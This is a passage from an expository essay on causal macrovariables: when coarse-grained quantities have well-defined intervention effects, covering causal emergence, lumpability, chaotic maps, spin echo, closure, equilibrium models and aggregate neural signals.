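| X₁ and Y₂ | yes | yes | each causes the other |
| X₂ and Y₁ | no | no | neither causes the other |

The first two cases are in the paper, and the other two follow from the same equations. These experimenters all study the same system, and none makes a mistake. Someone who can set all four variables will find that neither mean has a determinate effect on the other.

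The paper proposes defining causal direction in terms of a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if each elementary action either changes X while preserving the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. Suppose an urn contains red and blue balls, and a player can swap a ball for one of the other colour, or add or remove a red ball. A swap changes both counts but keeps their sum fixed, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the red count. So the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead, the direction would reverse, and the same swap would count as an intervention on the red balls rather than the blue ones.

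Traffic is a more practical case. A strict speed limit may reduce traffic on a road by sending drivers onto other roads, whereas better public transport reduces it without diverting them. The effect that reducing traffic on this road has on nearby roads therefore depends on the policy used.

This makes causal claims about the means depend on which actions the available equipment allows, but X₁ causes Y₁ regardless of what equipment anyone has.

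### A reading under which no experiment can refute a model

If setting X means changing X and affecting other variables only through X, then checking whether an action sets X requires a causal model, which may be the model in dispute. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated variables, A and B, each with a mean of 0. The data fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged.

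Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When another attempt leaves A's distribution unchanged, she says she was right.

Sofia accepts an action as the intended intervention only if the result matches her prediction. Someone who believed that B causes A could do the same. Given Omar's data, their model predicts that A will average 2.5 when B is set to 5. They could dismiss Omar's last experiment as an intervention on both variables.

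Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Suppose an action counts as an intervention whenever it meets the model's own definition, meaning that it changes the mechanisms of the chosen variables in the specified way and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Then every model that fits the observational data also correctly predicts the effect of every intervention, so no experiment can refute such a model.

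They then show that four reasonable-looking requirements lead to this circular reading:

- If an action produces exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
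- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph doesn't allow doesn't count as an intervention at all.

To see why, suppose that an action counts as do(B = 5) but gives a result that the model doesn't predict. By the last requirement, the result must respect the graph, so some more complicated intervention in the model, perhaps on every variable at once, would give exactly this result. If we add that intervention to those under consideration, the action counts as the complicated intervention because it has the same result. It also still counts as do(B = 5), because adding an intervention to the list doesn't change which actions count as the others. But the model predicts different results for the two interventions, so the action can't count as both. An action can therefore count as do(B = 5) only if it gives the result that the model predicts.

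### Stricter readings and their costs

Models become refutable again if we give up one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues consider a reading under which only *perfect* interventions count, meaning those that set a variable without regard to its causes. They apply it to a version of the cholesterol example in which LDL and HDL vary independently around 0, and a heart-disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. In observational data, the score rises by an average of 0.5 for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising average total cholesterol by 1 will raise the average score by 0.5.

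An action that raises average LDL by 1 actually raises the score by 2. On this reading, the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, so its result refutes the model, even if the experimenter has never heard of LDL. On the circular reading, a defender of the model could reply that the action must also have intervened on heart disease.

The drawback is that an experiment may refute a correct model. Suppose that A causes B, and an action raises A by 1 but also adds 3 to B directly. B still varies with A, so under this reading B counts as untouched and the action counts as an intervention on A alone. The model's prediction for B is then 3 too low.

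Another reading counts an action that changes several variables as an intervention on each of them separately. Omar's second action, which made A equal to 1 and B equal to 5, would then count as do(B = 5) and would refute Sofia's model even if A does cause B. This reading works only if nobody can change two variables at once, which is hard to guarantee for abstract variables.

A more flexible option is to count only the simplest action that sets the macrovariable to a given value. Suppose we pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week to see how it affects their hearts, and they take up exercise to compensate. The result doesn't show the effect of smoking, because smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to smoke. But this option requires a definition of "simplest", and whether the model is correct may depend on that definition.

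Jørgensen and colleagues show this with six positions, three on the left (1 to 3) and three on the right (4 to 6). Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and positions 2, 4 and 6 give −1. Someone who chooses positions at random gets +1 two-thirds of the time on the left and one-third of the time on the right. A coarse model records only the side and these two probabilities. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left-hand position at random. But if the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, it always leads to position 2, where the reward is −1, and the model is wrong.

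In established sciences, protocols and shared habits usually settle what counts as an intervention before anyone sees the result. Stating the action in advance is probably the best protection against Sofia's mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such a consensus exists for newer kinds of variables. Their example is a language model's honesty, which developers might try to increase through several training methods. People have no shared intuition about whether these methods count as the same intervention.

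### Effective information

The model of left and right was correct when "go left" meant a random choice among the left-hand positions. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, makes this policy general. If a macro-value has k realisations s₁, …, sₖ, the macro-intervention picks each with equal probability:

do(macro-value) = (1/k) × [do(s₁) + … + do(sₖ)].

For medium total cholesterol, this gives the same .45 risk of heart disease as the evenly split mixture of diets.

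Hoel compares descriptions of a system by their effective information, which Tononi and Sporns introduced in 2003. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the system moves to state j after an experimenter puts it in state i. If the experimenter picks among all n states with equal probability, the system moves to state j with probability qⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ. The effective information is

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ).

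Effective information measures, in bits, how much knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one, on average. It is 0 if every choice leads to the same probabilities for the next state, and log₂ n if each of the n choices leads with certainty to a different state. Hoel calls it causal emergence when a coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one.

His simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. From the eighth, it never moves. Here qⱼ is 1/8 for every state, so

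EI = (1/8) × [7 × log₂(8/7) + log₂ 8] ≈ .54 bits.

Hoel reports an effective information of .55 bits for the detailed description. If we group the first seven states together, each of the two resulting macro-states always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. With 1,000 states arranged in the same way, the detailed description would have only about .01 bits, but the coarse one would still have 1 bit.

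The averaging makes no difference to the macro-level effect in this example, because the system stays in the group whichever of the seven states the experimenter picks. The macro-intervention therefore has a determinate effect on the next macro-state (the property called lumpability). Hoel adds a chain in which the first seven states have different probabilities of leading to one another, to show that grouped states needn't be equivalent. But none of them leads to the eighth, so they still have the same effect at the macro-level.

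The extra information comes from how often the experimenter picks each state. Picking uniformly among the eight states puts the system in the eighth state one time in eight, while picking uniformly between the two groups puts it there half the time. An experimenter who uses the detailed description but picks the eighth state half the time also gets 1 bit, and one who uses the two groups but picks the larger group seven times out of eight gets .54 bits.

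Hoel compares this to Claude Shannon's channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry when the sender chooses the best frequency for each signal. In Hoel's view, a coarse description works like a code that avoids signals the receiver can't tell apart. The comparison is apt, but capacity is a property of the channel, and here a sender can reach it without grouping any states.

### Averages that hide disagreement

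In a modified chain, the seventh state leads to the eighth half the time and otherwise moves at random among the first seven, while the other states behave as before. The larger group no longer has a determinate effect on the next macro-state, because six of its states never lead to the eighth and one does so with probability .5. Hoel's macro-intervention averages these probabilities to 1/14, or about .07, which is not the probability for any of the seven states.

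| Description | EI, original chain | EI, altered chain |
|---|---|---|
| eight separate states | .54 | .57 |
| states 1–6 together, 7 and 8 separate | .92 | .67 |
| states 1–7 together, 8 separate | 1.00 | .81 |

In the altered chain, the two-group description still has more effective information than the eight separate states. It also has more than the three-group description, which is unambiguous because states 1 to 6 act alike. Choosing a description by effective information would therefore favor the two-group description, even though it is ambiguous.

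Eberhardt and Lee (2022) make this objection to Hoel's theory in *Causal Emergence*, arguing that its macrovariables allow significantly ambiguous interventions, which the averaging resolves only by an arbitrary rule. One of their referees thought that combining causes with opposing effects should lower the measured information, so the theory would tend to reject such groupings. In the altered chain, the score does fall, from 1 to .81, but this penalty may be too small to matter.

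Eberhardt and Lee also object that coarse-graining a process and running it for several steps can give different results depending on which comes first. Suppose the system moves from the seventh state to the eighth half the time and otherwise stays in the seventh. The macro-model again gives a 1/14 chance of leaving the larger group at each step, or 13.8% over two steps. Running the detailed process for two steps from a random state in the group gives 16.8%. The results differ because after one step the system is more likely to be in the seventh state than in any of the other six, but the macro-model still treats all seven as equally likely.

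Hoel defends fixed weights by suggesting that nature may sometimes act on a system with regular frequencies. That would justify using those frequencies, which need not be equal, as the weights.

### The switch and the dimmer

The dimmer that Chvykov and Hoel compare with a two-position switch raises the same question about weights. Their formula for small errors shows how quickly the dimmer loses its advantage. Let both the setting and the brightness run from 0 to 1, with brightness equal to the intended setting apart from errors. If the errors in setting the dimmer and in measuring the brightness both have standard deviation δ, then

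EI ≈ −½ log₂(4πe δ²).

With δ = .03, the dimmer has about 2.5 bits of effective information and the switch has 1. The formula's estimate for the dimmer falls to 1 bit at δ ≈ .09, where the formula is already only approximate. A switch that uses only the two ends still has nearly 1 bit, because errors of this size rarely make one end look like the other.

Beyond that point, the switch has more effective information than the dimmer. As in the eight-state chain, the gain comes from the weights, because someone with a dimmer can also set it to each end half the time.

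### Is the uniform choice arbitrary?

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) keeps equal weights in the definition of effective information for a practical reason, which is that the result then depends only on the system's mechanism. Weighting by observed frequencies would bring in habits that have nothing to do with the mechanism. For example, a light switch's power over a bulb would depend on how often people in the house used it, as Comolatti and Hoel (2022) point out in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*.

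But equal weights depend on how we list the states. Suppose a better instrument reveals that Hoel's eighth state is really seven states, and that the system moves at random among them. The detailed description now has 14 states and 1 bit of effective information instead of .54. The coarse description still has 1 bit, so the causal emergence has disappeared, although the two groups behave as before.

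In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson objects that causal emergence adds nothing fundamentally new to the usual scientific practice of using higher levels of abstraction to make predictions and tell useful causal stories. Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that this criticism comes from misunderstanding the theory. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks how far the theory is about causation or emergence. Aaronson's objection seems right at least in the eight-state chain, because choosing the weights differently gives the detailed description the same 1 bit.

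Comolatti and Hoel reply to the charge of arbitrariness by testing whether causal emergence depends on one measure or one set of weights. They apply a dozen measures of causal strength, from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, to a system with 16 states in two groups of eight. Each state leads only to states in the other group, with varying amounts of noise. They use three sets of weights: equal weights on all states, the frequencies with which the states naturally occur, and equal weights on states similar to the current one. Every measure shows causal emergence in some conditions. The only combination of measure and weights that never does is overall effective information with natural frequencies.

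In that exception, both descriptions use the same weights, so grouping states can't add information about what happens next. The other measures can still rise because many of them depend on how reliably a cause produces a particular effect, and a coarse effect is easier to produce than a detailed one. In Hoel's eight-state chain, putting the system in state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7, but it leads to some state in the group with certainty. The detailed cause produces that coarse effect as reliably as the coarse cause does.

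The study also doesn't address the objection about ambiguity. All the states in a group lead to the same macro-state by construction, so averaging over them can't obscure any differences in which macro-state results.

### The 2025 revision

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) revises the measure. One of its scores divides effective information by log₂ n, the largest possible value for n states. Grouping the first seven states of the eight-state chain raises this score from .18 to 1. The revision also covers a case that the earlier theory did not. If eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its group, effective information is 1 bit whether or not we group the states. The new score rises from ⅓ to 1 when we group them, because each macro-state leads to itself with certainty.

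Hoel still recommends equal weights, but argues that detecting causal emergence no longer requires them under the revised theory. With two equal groups, there is a gain even when both descriptions use natural frequencies. This answers part of the objection, but the size of the gain still depends on how finely we list the states. For example, splitting the eighth state of the original chain into seven would raise the detailed description's score from .18 to .26.

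In the revised theory, Hoel also tracks how the score changes as he groups more states, instead of selecting a single best description. He adds up the gains and credits each level of grouping with its own contribution. A detailed description therefore keeps its causal role even when a coarser one scores higher.

Hoel now also discards any coarse description that doesn't match the detailed dynamics, a change that matters more for ambiguous manipulations. He tests for a match by starting the system in each possible state and comparing the two descriptions over the next five steps. The altered chain fails at the first step, because the seventh state leads to the eighth with probability .5, while the macro-model assigns that transition a probability of 1/14.

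By restricting the macrovariables, this removes the ambiguity that Eberhardt and Lee objected to. The macro-intervention still averages over realisations, but they all have the same effect on the next macro-state, so the weights no longer affect the outcome. The test allows no mismatch, so it also excludes groupings that are very nearly exact, which probably include most of the groupings that scientists use.

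## Coarse states over time, and the macrovariables of physics

The two groups in Hoel's eight-state chain behave like the states of a simpler chain, which is true of few groupings. Knowing the current group lets you predict the next one as well as knowing the exact state would, and the same holds at every later step.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* how to turn a process over time into a causal model by giving each time step its own variables. The state at one step then causes the state at the next, so we can ask whether setting the current group has a determinate effect on the next group.

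### Strong and weak lumpability

A grouping is strongly lumpable if all the states in a group have the same chance of moving to each group. This is the condition for the current group to have a determinate effect on the next group. If it holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, because the next group in turn has a determinate effect on the one after it.

Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* contains a well-known example about the weather in the Land of Oz, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) also uses. Rain and snow each last another day with probability 1/2 and change to each of the other two kinds of weather with probability 1/4. A sunny day is followed by rain or snow, each with probability 1/2. We can group rain and snow as "bad weather" because the probability of sun the next day is 1/4 after either one. Grouping rain and sun as "no snow" doesn't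 work, because the probability of snow the next day is 1/4 after rain but 1/2 after sun.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a physical example, the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the n molecules is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that number rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n and falls by one with probability qz/n. For example, if q = 1 and 10 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left rises with probability 3/4, whichever 10 they are. Simulating this number therefore requires only 41 states, instead of about a trillion arrangements of the molecules, and loses no accuracy.

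A grouping is weakly lumpable if, for at least one starting distribution, the sequence of groups is memoryless, meaning that earlier groups don't help to predict the next one once the current group is known. Rosas and colleagues describe a system with four states, grouped as A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. But if an experimenter sets the group to A, the next group depends on which state they use to do it. State 1 always leads to A, and state 2 always leads to B.

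The coin-toss prediction works because the earlier groups carry no information about which state the system is in within its current group. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) calls this "exact lumping". If the system starts in its stationary distribution, the one that stays the same from step to step, the states within the current group always keep their stationary proportions, whatever groups came before. If an experimenter sets the state directly, the proportions change and the prediction fails, as with Englberger and Dhami's effect-focused abstractions. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) concludes more generally that a coarse description can be complete for observation but not for intervention.

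Weak lumpability is therefore mostly a property of systems that have reached their stationary distribution. *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) cites a theorem for regular chains, which can get from any state to any other in some fixed number of steps. If such a chain is weakly lumpable for at least one starting distribution, it is also weakly lumpable for the stationary one, and the lumped chain has the same transition probabilities in both cases.

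### The tent map

The tent map produces coin tosses from deterministic dynamics. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 2x if x is below 1/2, and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. If x starts uniformly distributed, it stays that way. Call x "left" if it is below 1/2 and "right" if it is above. Points in the lower half of the left side stay left at the next step and points in the upper half go right, so each happens with probability 1/2. Each sequence of n symbols corresponds to one interval of starting points of length 1/2ⁿ, so all sequences of length n are equally likely.

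*Causation entropy from symbolic representations of dynamical systems* (2015) notes that this is strange, since each value of x completely determines the next. The independence also depends on where the range is cut. Cutting it at .47 instead of .5 gives symbols that each depend on the previous four, and cutting it at .516 gives symbols that each depend on the previous five, to the accuracy of the numerical test.

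"Set the state to left" does not determine whether the next state is left or right. From .1 the system moves to .2, which is left, but from .4 it moves to .8, which is right. Both paths reach .4 at the second step and are identical from then on, but other pairs of paths never meet. For example, from .4 the system alternates between .8 and .4 forever, whereas from 1/3 it moves to 2/3 and stays there.

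*What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) shows that, apart from a few boundary cases, each infinite sequence of lefts and rights comes from exactly one starting point. An experimenter with perfect control could produce practically any sequence by choosing x precisely enough. The reason is easiest to see in the doubling map, a closely related map that Monthus (2023) analyses in *Large deviations and conditioning for chaotic non-invertible deterministic maps*. In this map, the symbols are the binary digits of x, and each step deletes the first digit.

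Real equipment can't set infinitely many digits. Suppose an experimenter aims at .4 or at 1/3 but misses by up to .1 either way, with small errors more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution). The probability of finding the system on the left is then:

| Steps after the intervention | Exactly .4 | Exactly 1/3 | Spread around .4 | Spread around 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .01 |
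| 2 | 1 | 0 | .72 | .17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | .20 | .31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | .51 | .48 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | .48 | .49 |

The two spread-out interventions become almost indistinguishable within four steps. Rudnicki (2024), in *Ergodic and chaotic properties of some biological models*, proves that this always happens if the starting distribution is smooth enough. The steepest slope of the probability density at least halves at each step, so the density approaches the uniform one. The result does not apply to an intervention that sets an exact point, because a point has no smooth density. More precise equipment delays the flattening by about one step for each halving of the error, so an experimenter accurate to one part in a million could still control the symbols for about 20 steps.

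After enough steps, the probability of left is close to 1/2 whether the experimenter started on the left or on the right. "Left" then has a determinate effect on later symbols, but only because that effect is zero.

### Temperature, pressure and typical states

A gas also loses its initial microscopic details quickly, but it keeps its energy. In ordinary air, each molecule collides several billion times a second. Within a few nanoseconds, these collisions give the velocities in any small region the distribution that corresponds to its temperature, almost regardless of how they started. Heat takes minutes to spread across ten centimetres of still air. Warming the gas with a flame produces different micro-states from warming it with an electric coil, but the differences disappear long before the temperature changes much. Temperature and pressure work as causes because they change slowly compared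 with the details they leave out.

They don't work for every realisation, though. Suppose a gas starts in the left half of a box and spreads through the whole box. If we could then reverse the velocity of every molecule, the gas would retrace its path and collect in the left half again. The reversed gas has the same temperature, pressure and density as any other gas that fills the box, yet it has a very different future.

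Such states are extremely rare. For an ideal gas of N molecules, only 1/2ᴺ of the states that fill the box will have every molecule in the left half at a given later moment. For 100 molecules, that is less than one in 10³⁰. Physicists call the behaviour of the overwhelming majority of states typical. Temperature thus meets Woodward's weaker condition, that almost all realisations have the same effect. No ordinary way of preparing a gas selects the exceptions.

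### The spin echo

Experimenters can't reverse the velocities in a gas, but they can do something similar with atomic nuclei. Erwin Hahn discovered this effect, called the spin echo, in 1950. Hydrogen nuclei act like tiny magnets. In the usual version today, a radio pulse makes the hydrogen nuclei in a sample of water all point in the same direction, at right angles to a strong magnetic field. They then rotate around the field, and their combined magnetisation produces a signal. Because the field is slightly uneven, some rotate faster than others. After, say, 10 milliseconds, they point in all directions around the field, and their magnetisation cancels out.

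A second pulse then turns every lead into an equal lag. A nucleus that rotates faster than average by ω has gained an angle ωT after a time T, and the pulse changes this to −ωT. During a further time T the nucleus gains ωT again, which brings the angle to zero. This is true for every nucleus whatever its speed, so 10 milliseconds after the second pulse they all line up and the signal returns.

Just after the second pulse, the sample has no magnetisation at right angles to the field. A sample whose nuclei point in random directions around the circle also has none, but it never gives an echo. Setting the magnetisation to zero therefore doesn't determine what it will be 10 milliseconds later. The relation between each nucleus's angle and its speed still holds the information that the magnetisation leaves out. This information fades with time because nuclei also disturb one another in ways the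 pulse can't undo, so the echo is weaker after a longer wait.

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) argues that the right grouping of micro-states depends on which quantity we want to predict, how far ahead, and what conditions the system will meet in the meantime. The spin echo fits this view. Before the second pulse, the fanned-out sample and the random one would both stay at zero if left alone, so someone who never uses a second pulse can safely group them.

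### Memory as a trace of missing variables

*Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (2026) gives another example, using heat flow in a simple gas model whose particles can have only three velocities. Two starting states with the same energy and heat flow at every point later had different temperatures, because they differed in another property of the velocities. Leaving that property out caused errors that no adjustment to the remaining equations could remove.

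Physicists describe what happens to omitted variables with the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, named after Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig. A system with two variables is enough to show the idea. Let x be the variable we keep and y the one we drop, with

xₜ₊₁ = .5xₜ + .2yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = .2xₜ + d·yₜ.

We can remove y by repeatedly substituting its equation into the equation for x. This gives

xₜ₊₁ = .5xₜ + .04(xₜ₋₁ + d·xₜ₋₂ + d²·xₜ₋₃ + …) + .2dᵗy₀,

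where the sum in brackets goes back to x₀. The next value of x now depends on three things: the present value, a weighted sum of past values, and the starting value of y. The weighted sum is the memory term. It appears because past values of x affected y, and y still carries their influence. In most applications nobody knows y₀, so physicists treat the last term as noise.

How much this matters depends on d. With d = .1, the weights shrink tenfold at each step, and a model with little or no memory works well. With d = .9, they take about 22 steps to shrink as much. The formalism thus makes precise the point about temperature, that we can ignore variables that settle quickly.

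Memory can also be a sign that a coarse description leaves out hidden variables. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) shows how to work out the number of hidden variables from experiments that repeatedly restart the system in a standard condition. Suppose each run starts with x = 1 and a hidden variable y = 0. After one step, x is .5. If x depended only on its own last value, it would be .25 after two steps, but it is actually .29. The extra .04 comes from x's effect on y in the first step and y's effect on x in the second.

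Even with a memory term, some interventions on x remain ambiguous. The term uses past values of x as a record of y, and this record is reliable only if nothing else has changed y. If an experimenter sets x by a method that also adds 1 to y, the prediction for the next x will be wrong by .2, however many past values it uses.

### Computational mechanics and closure

James Crutchfield and colleagues developed computational mechanics, which groups two histories together if they lead to the same probabilities for the entire future. These groups are called causal states. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts as well as the full history.

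Rosas and colleagues give the example of a system that cycles through four states, a → b → c → d → a. Suppose we can see only whether it is in A = {a, b} or B = {c, d}. We then see the sequence AABBAABB and so on. We can't predict the next letter from the latest one alone, but we can from the latest two, so the ε-machine has four causal states: AA, AB, BB and BA.

Rosas and colleagues use this approach to define three ways in which a coarse process can be self-contained. It is informationally closed if the system's detailed history predicts the coarse future no better than the coarse history does. It is causally closed if its ε-machine matches a second machine that groups detailed histories by the coarse futures they lead to. They prove that these two kinds of closure are equivalent. Computational closure requires only that the causal states of the coarse process be groupings of the causal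 states of the detailed one. For coarse-grainings of the current state, it follows from the other two kinds but doesn't imply them. For example, the four-state system that imitates coin tosses is computationally closed, because past tosses don't help predict the next one and so the coarse ε-machine has just one state. It isn't causally closed, because the detailed state determines the next toss.

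The cycle is causally closed, but setting the coarse variable to A leads to A if the system is in state a and to B if it is in state b. The coarse history distinguishes these states only if nobody intervenes. "A preceded by B" normally means that the system is in state a, but an experimenter who has just moved it from c to b has also produced an A preceded by a B. Rosas and colleagues warn that their causal states support claims about interventions only if the detailed process is fully observed, or if its probabilities stay the same under intervention. The cycle shows that full observation isn't enough when predicting the coarse variable requires its past. The problem goes away if the coarse process is also memoryless. Rosas and colleagues prove that closure then implies strong lumpability, for stationary processes that can reach every state and don't run in a fixed cycle.

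Physical quantities don't always pass this stricter test. Rosas and colleagues show that the energy of a simple model magnet is causally closed, provided that swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged. In many models, however, spins interact only with their neighbours. In a ring of six spins, for example, the energy might depend on the number of boundaries between up and down spins. One down spin gives two boundaries, and so do three adjacent down spins. Flipping one spin can remove both boundaries in the first case but not in the second, so the two states have the same energy but different chances of losing energy at the next step.

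### Cellular automata and renormalisation

In a simple cellular automaton, cells arranged in a circle are each 0 or 1, and all of them update together by the same local rule. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Under rule 60, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its left neighbour.

Rosas and colleagues coarse-grain both automata by parity, recording only whether the total number of 1s is odd or even. Rule 150 preserves parity because each cell counts towards three cells at the next step. Under rule 60, each cell counts towards two, so the next total is always even. Setting the parity has a determinate effect on the next parity in both automata, but the choice of parity makes a difference only under rule 150.

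The exact number of 1s is a worse choice, although it sounds more informative. On a circle of six cells under rule 150, two adjacent 1s lead to two 1s at the next step, whereas two 1s on opposite sides lead to six.

Rule 60 also allows a coarse-graining that reproduces the original rule. Each cell's new value is the sum of its own value and its neighbour's, modulo 2. After two steps, a cell's value is the sum of its original value, twice its neighbour's, and that of the next cell beyond, again modulo 2. Twice the neighbour's value is always even, so it drops out. If we keep every second cell of a circle with an even number of cells and look at every second step, the remaining cells follow rule 60 exactly. The cells we dropped affect the kept cells after one step but not after two.

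Renormalisation repeats this kind of coarse-graining and tracks how the description changes. Suppose we have many independent random quantities with the same distribution, and we replace each pair by its sum divided by √2. The variance stays the same. The skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, shrinks by a factor of √2, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are, halves. After 20 rounds, the excess kurtosis is about a millionth of its original value. A nonzero mean grows by a factor of √2 each time. Physicists call properties that shrink in this way irrelevant and those that grow relevant. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant properties behave alike on large scales.

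This explains why very different materials can obey the same laws. Near a fluid's critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the remaining temperature difference. The magnetisation of some magnets disappears with the same power. The microscopic details are therefore irrelevant to the power, though they do affect the critical temperature, which varies a great deal between materials.

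Rosas and colleagues interpret computational closure similarly. If it holds, we can find the best model of the coarse process by coarse-graining the best model of the detailed one, without starting again from coarse data.

### Intervening and reaching equilibrium

Many scientific models leave out time and describe only where a system settles. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem about when such a model gives the right answers for interventions. They consider a process

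Xₜ₊₁ = AXₜ + E,

where X is a list of variables, A is a matrix, and E is random but stays constant over time. A must be a contraction, which means that each step brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor. An intervention must hold its variables at their chosen values at all times. The process then always converges, and its limit follows the causal model

Yᵢ = (Σⱼ≠ᵢ AᵢⱼYⱼ + Eᵢ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ).

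This model is an exact transformation of the process, with a coarse-graining map that sends the whole history to its limit. At equilibrium a variable no longer changes, so Yᵢ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼYⱼ + Eᵢ, and collecting the terms in Yᵢ gives the model's equation. In the earlier example with d = .1, holding x at 1 makes y settle at .2/.9, or about .22. The equilibrium model can contain loops in which x causes y and y causes x, even though causes always come before their effects in the detailed process.

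The result depends on these conditions. If someone sets x to 1 once and then stops controlling it, y returns to its old value, not to .22. If the noise changes at every step, the process keeps fluctuating and does not converge. If the system has several attractors, its final state may depend on its state before the intervention.

A bath with the tap running and the plug out shows a more interesting failure. Water flows in at 10 litres a minute, and a tenth of the water in the bath flows out each minute, so the bath settles at 100 litres, where the outflow is also 10 litres a minute. If someone uses a bucket to hold the volume at 50 litres, the outflow falls to 5 litres a minute. But someone who only ever sees baths at equilibrium will find that the outflow always equals the inflow and the volume is always ten times the outflow. They might naturally conclude that the inflow determines the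 outflow and the outflow determines the volume, and so wrongly predict that holding the volume at 50 litres won't affect the outflow.

Intervening on the bath and then letting it settle thus gives a different result from letting it settle and then intervening on the equilibrium model. The theorem doesn't cover the bath, because any water that doesn't flow out is still there the next minute. In a model with volume and outflow as separate variables, the coefficient of volume on itself is 1, so A isn't a contraction and the formula would divide by zero. Some interventions also remove the equilibrium. If a pump holds the outflow at 8 litres a minute, the volume rises by 2 litres a minute until the bath overflows.

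### Two kinds of error

Few coarse descriptions are exact, so we need to measure their error. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define a closure defect. From a given starting state, we can run the detailed process for one step and coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain first and then run the coarse model. The defect is the largest difference between the two results across all permitted starting states.

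In the altered eight-state chain, the seventh state leaves its group with probability .5 and the six others never leave. Hoel's average of 1/14 gives a defect of about .43, while a leaving probability of .25 gives the smallest possible defect, .25. But if the only permitted way to start in the group is to pick one of the seven states at random, the average has zero defect. Similarly, in the tent map, the next symbol is a fair coin toss if x starts uniformly distributed over one half of the interval, but if experimenters can choose any point, even the best coarse model has a defect of 1/2.

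A small closure defect isn't enough by itself, because a description that puts all states in one group has no defect. Liu and Zhang therefore also ask how accurately a macro-state predicts the micro-states it summarises, and hold that a usable coarse-graining needs both errors to be small. This rules out the single group but seems too strict as a general requirement. The temperature of a gas gives almost no information about where any particular molecule is, and a bit can have a determinate effect even though nobody can recover the voltage from it. For deciding what to change, it would be enough for the macrovariable to keep the distinctions that matter to the chosen effect.

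## Coarse variables in neuroscience

Neuroscientists cannot record or control every neuron in a human brain, so they use coarser variables, such as a region's average activity, the strength of a rhythm, or the position of a neural population's activity along a trajectory. Neural circuits often preserve and respond to the details these variables leave out, unlike a gas, where collisions quickly erase the details that temperature leaves out. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that each coarse variable has a well-defined effect.

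### Signals that are already aggregates

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels. Weichwald and Peters (2020) point out in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* that each voxel reflects the activity of thousands of neurons. So does a local field potential, the voltage that an electrode picks up from the tissue around it. An electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded from the scalp, is roughly a weighted sum of electrical activity across the cortex. The strength of a rhythm in any of these signals is even coarser, because different groups of neurons can produce the same strength.

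Weichwald and Peters adapt the cholesterol example to neurons. Suppose one kind of activity, L, delays movement and another, H, increases attention, so that a person's reaction time in milliseconds is 300 + 10L − 10H. A recording that adds the two gives only T = L + H. Raising T by 1 slows the person by 10 milliseconds if the extra activity is in L, and speeds them up by 10 if it is in H.

The problem can be worse when researchers observe people without intervening, because two people whose brains work in exactly the same way can seem to have opposite mechanisms. If L and H vary independently, reaction time rises by an average of 5 milliseconds per unit of T in a person whose L has three times the variance of H, and falls by an average of 5 milliseconds in a person whose H has three times the variance of L.

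Weichwald and Peters recommend checking whether a model stays the same across people, recording sessions and tasks. That check would reveal the problem here, because the slope changes sign from one person to the next. But if L and H varied in the same proportions in everybody, the slope would be stable and the model would pass the check, even though T would still be ambiguous.

Setting these signals directly is difficult too. Magnetic or electrical stimulation through the skull affects a broad area, and people respond to it differently. Surgeons can implant electrodes in some patients, but it is unclear how the current corresponds to an intervention on a voxel's blood oxygen. Most of the best evidence therefore comes from animals.

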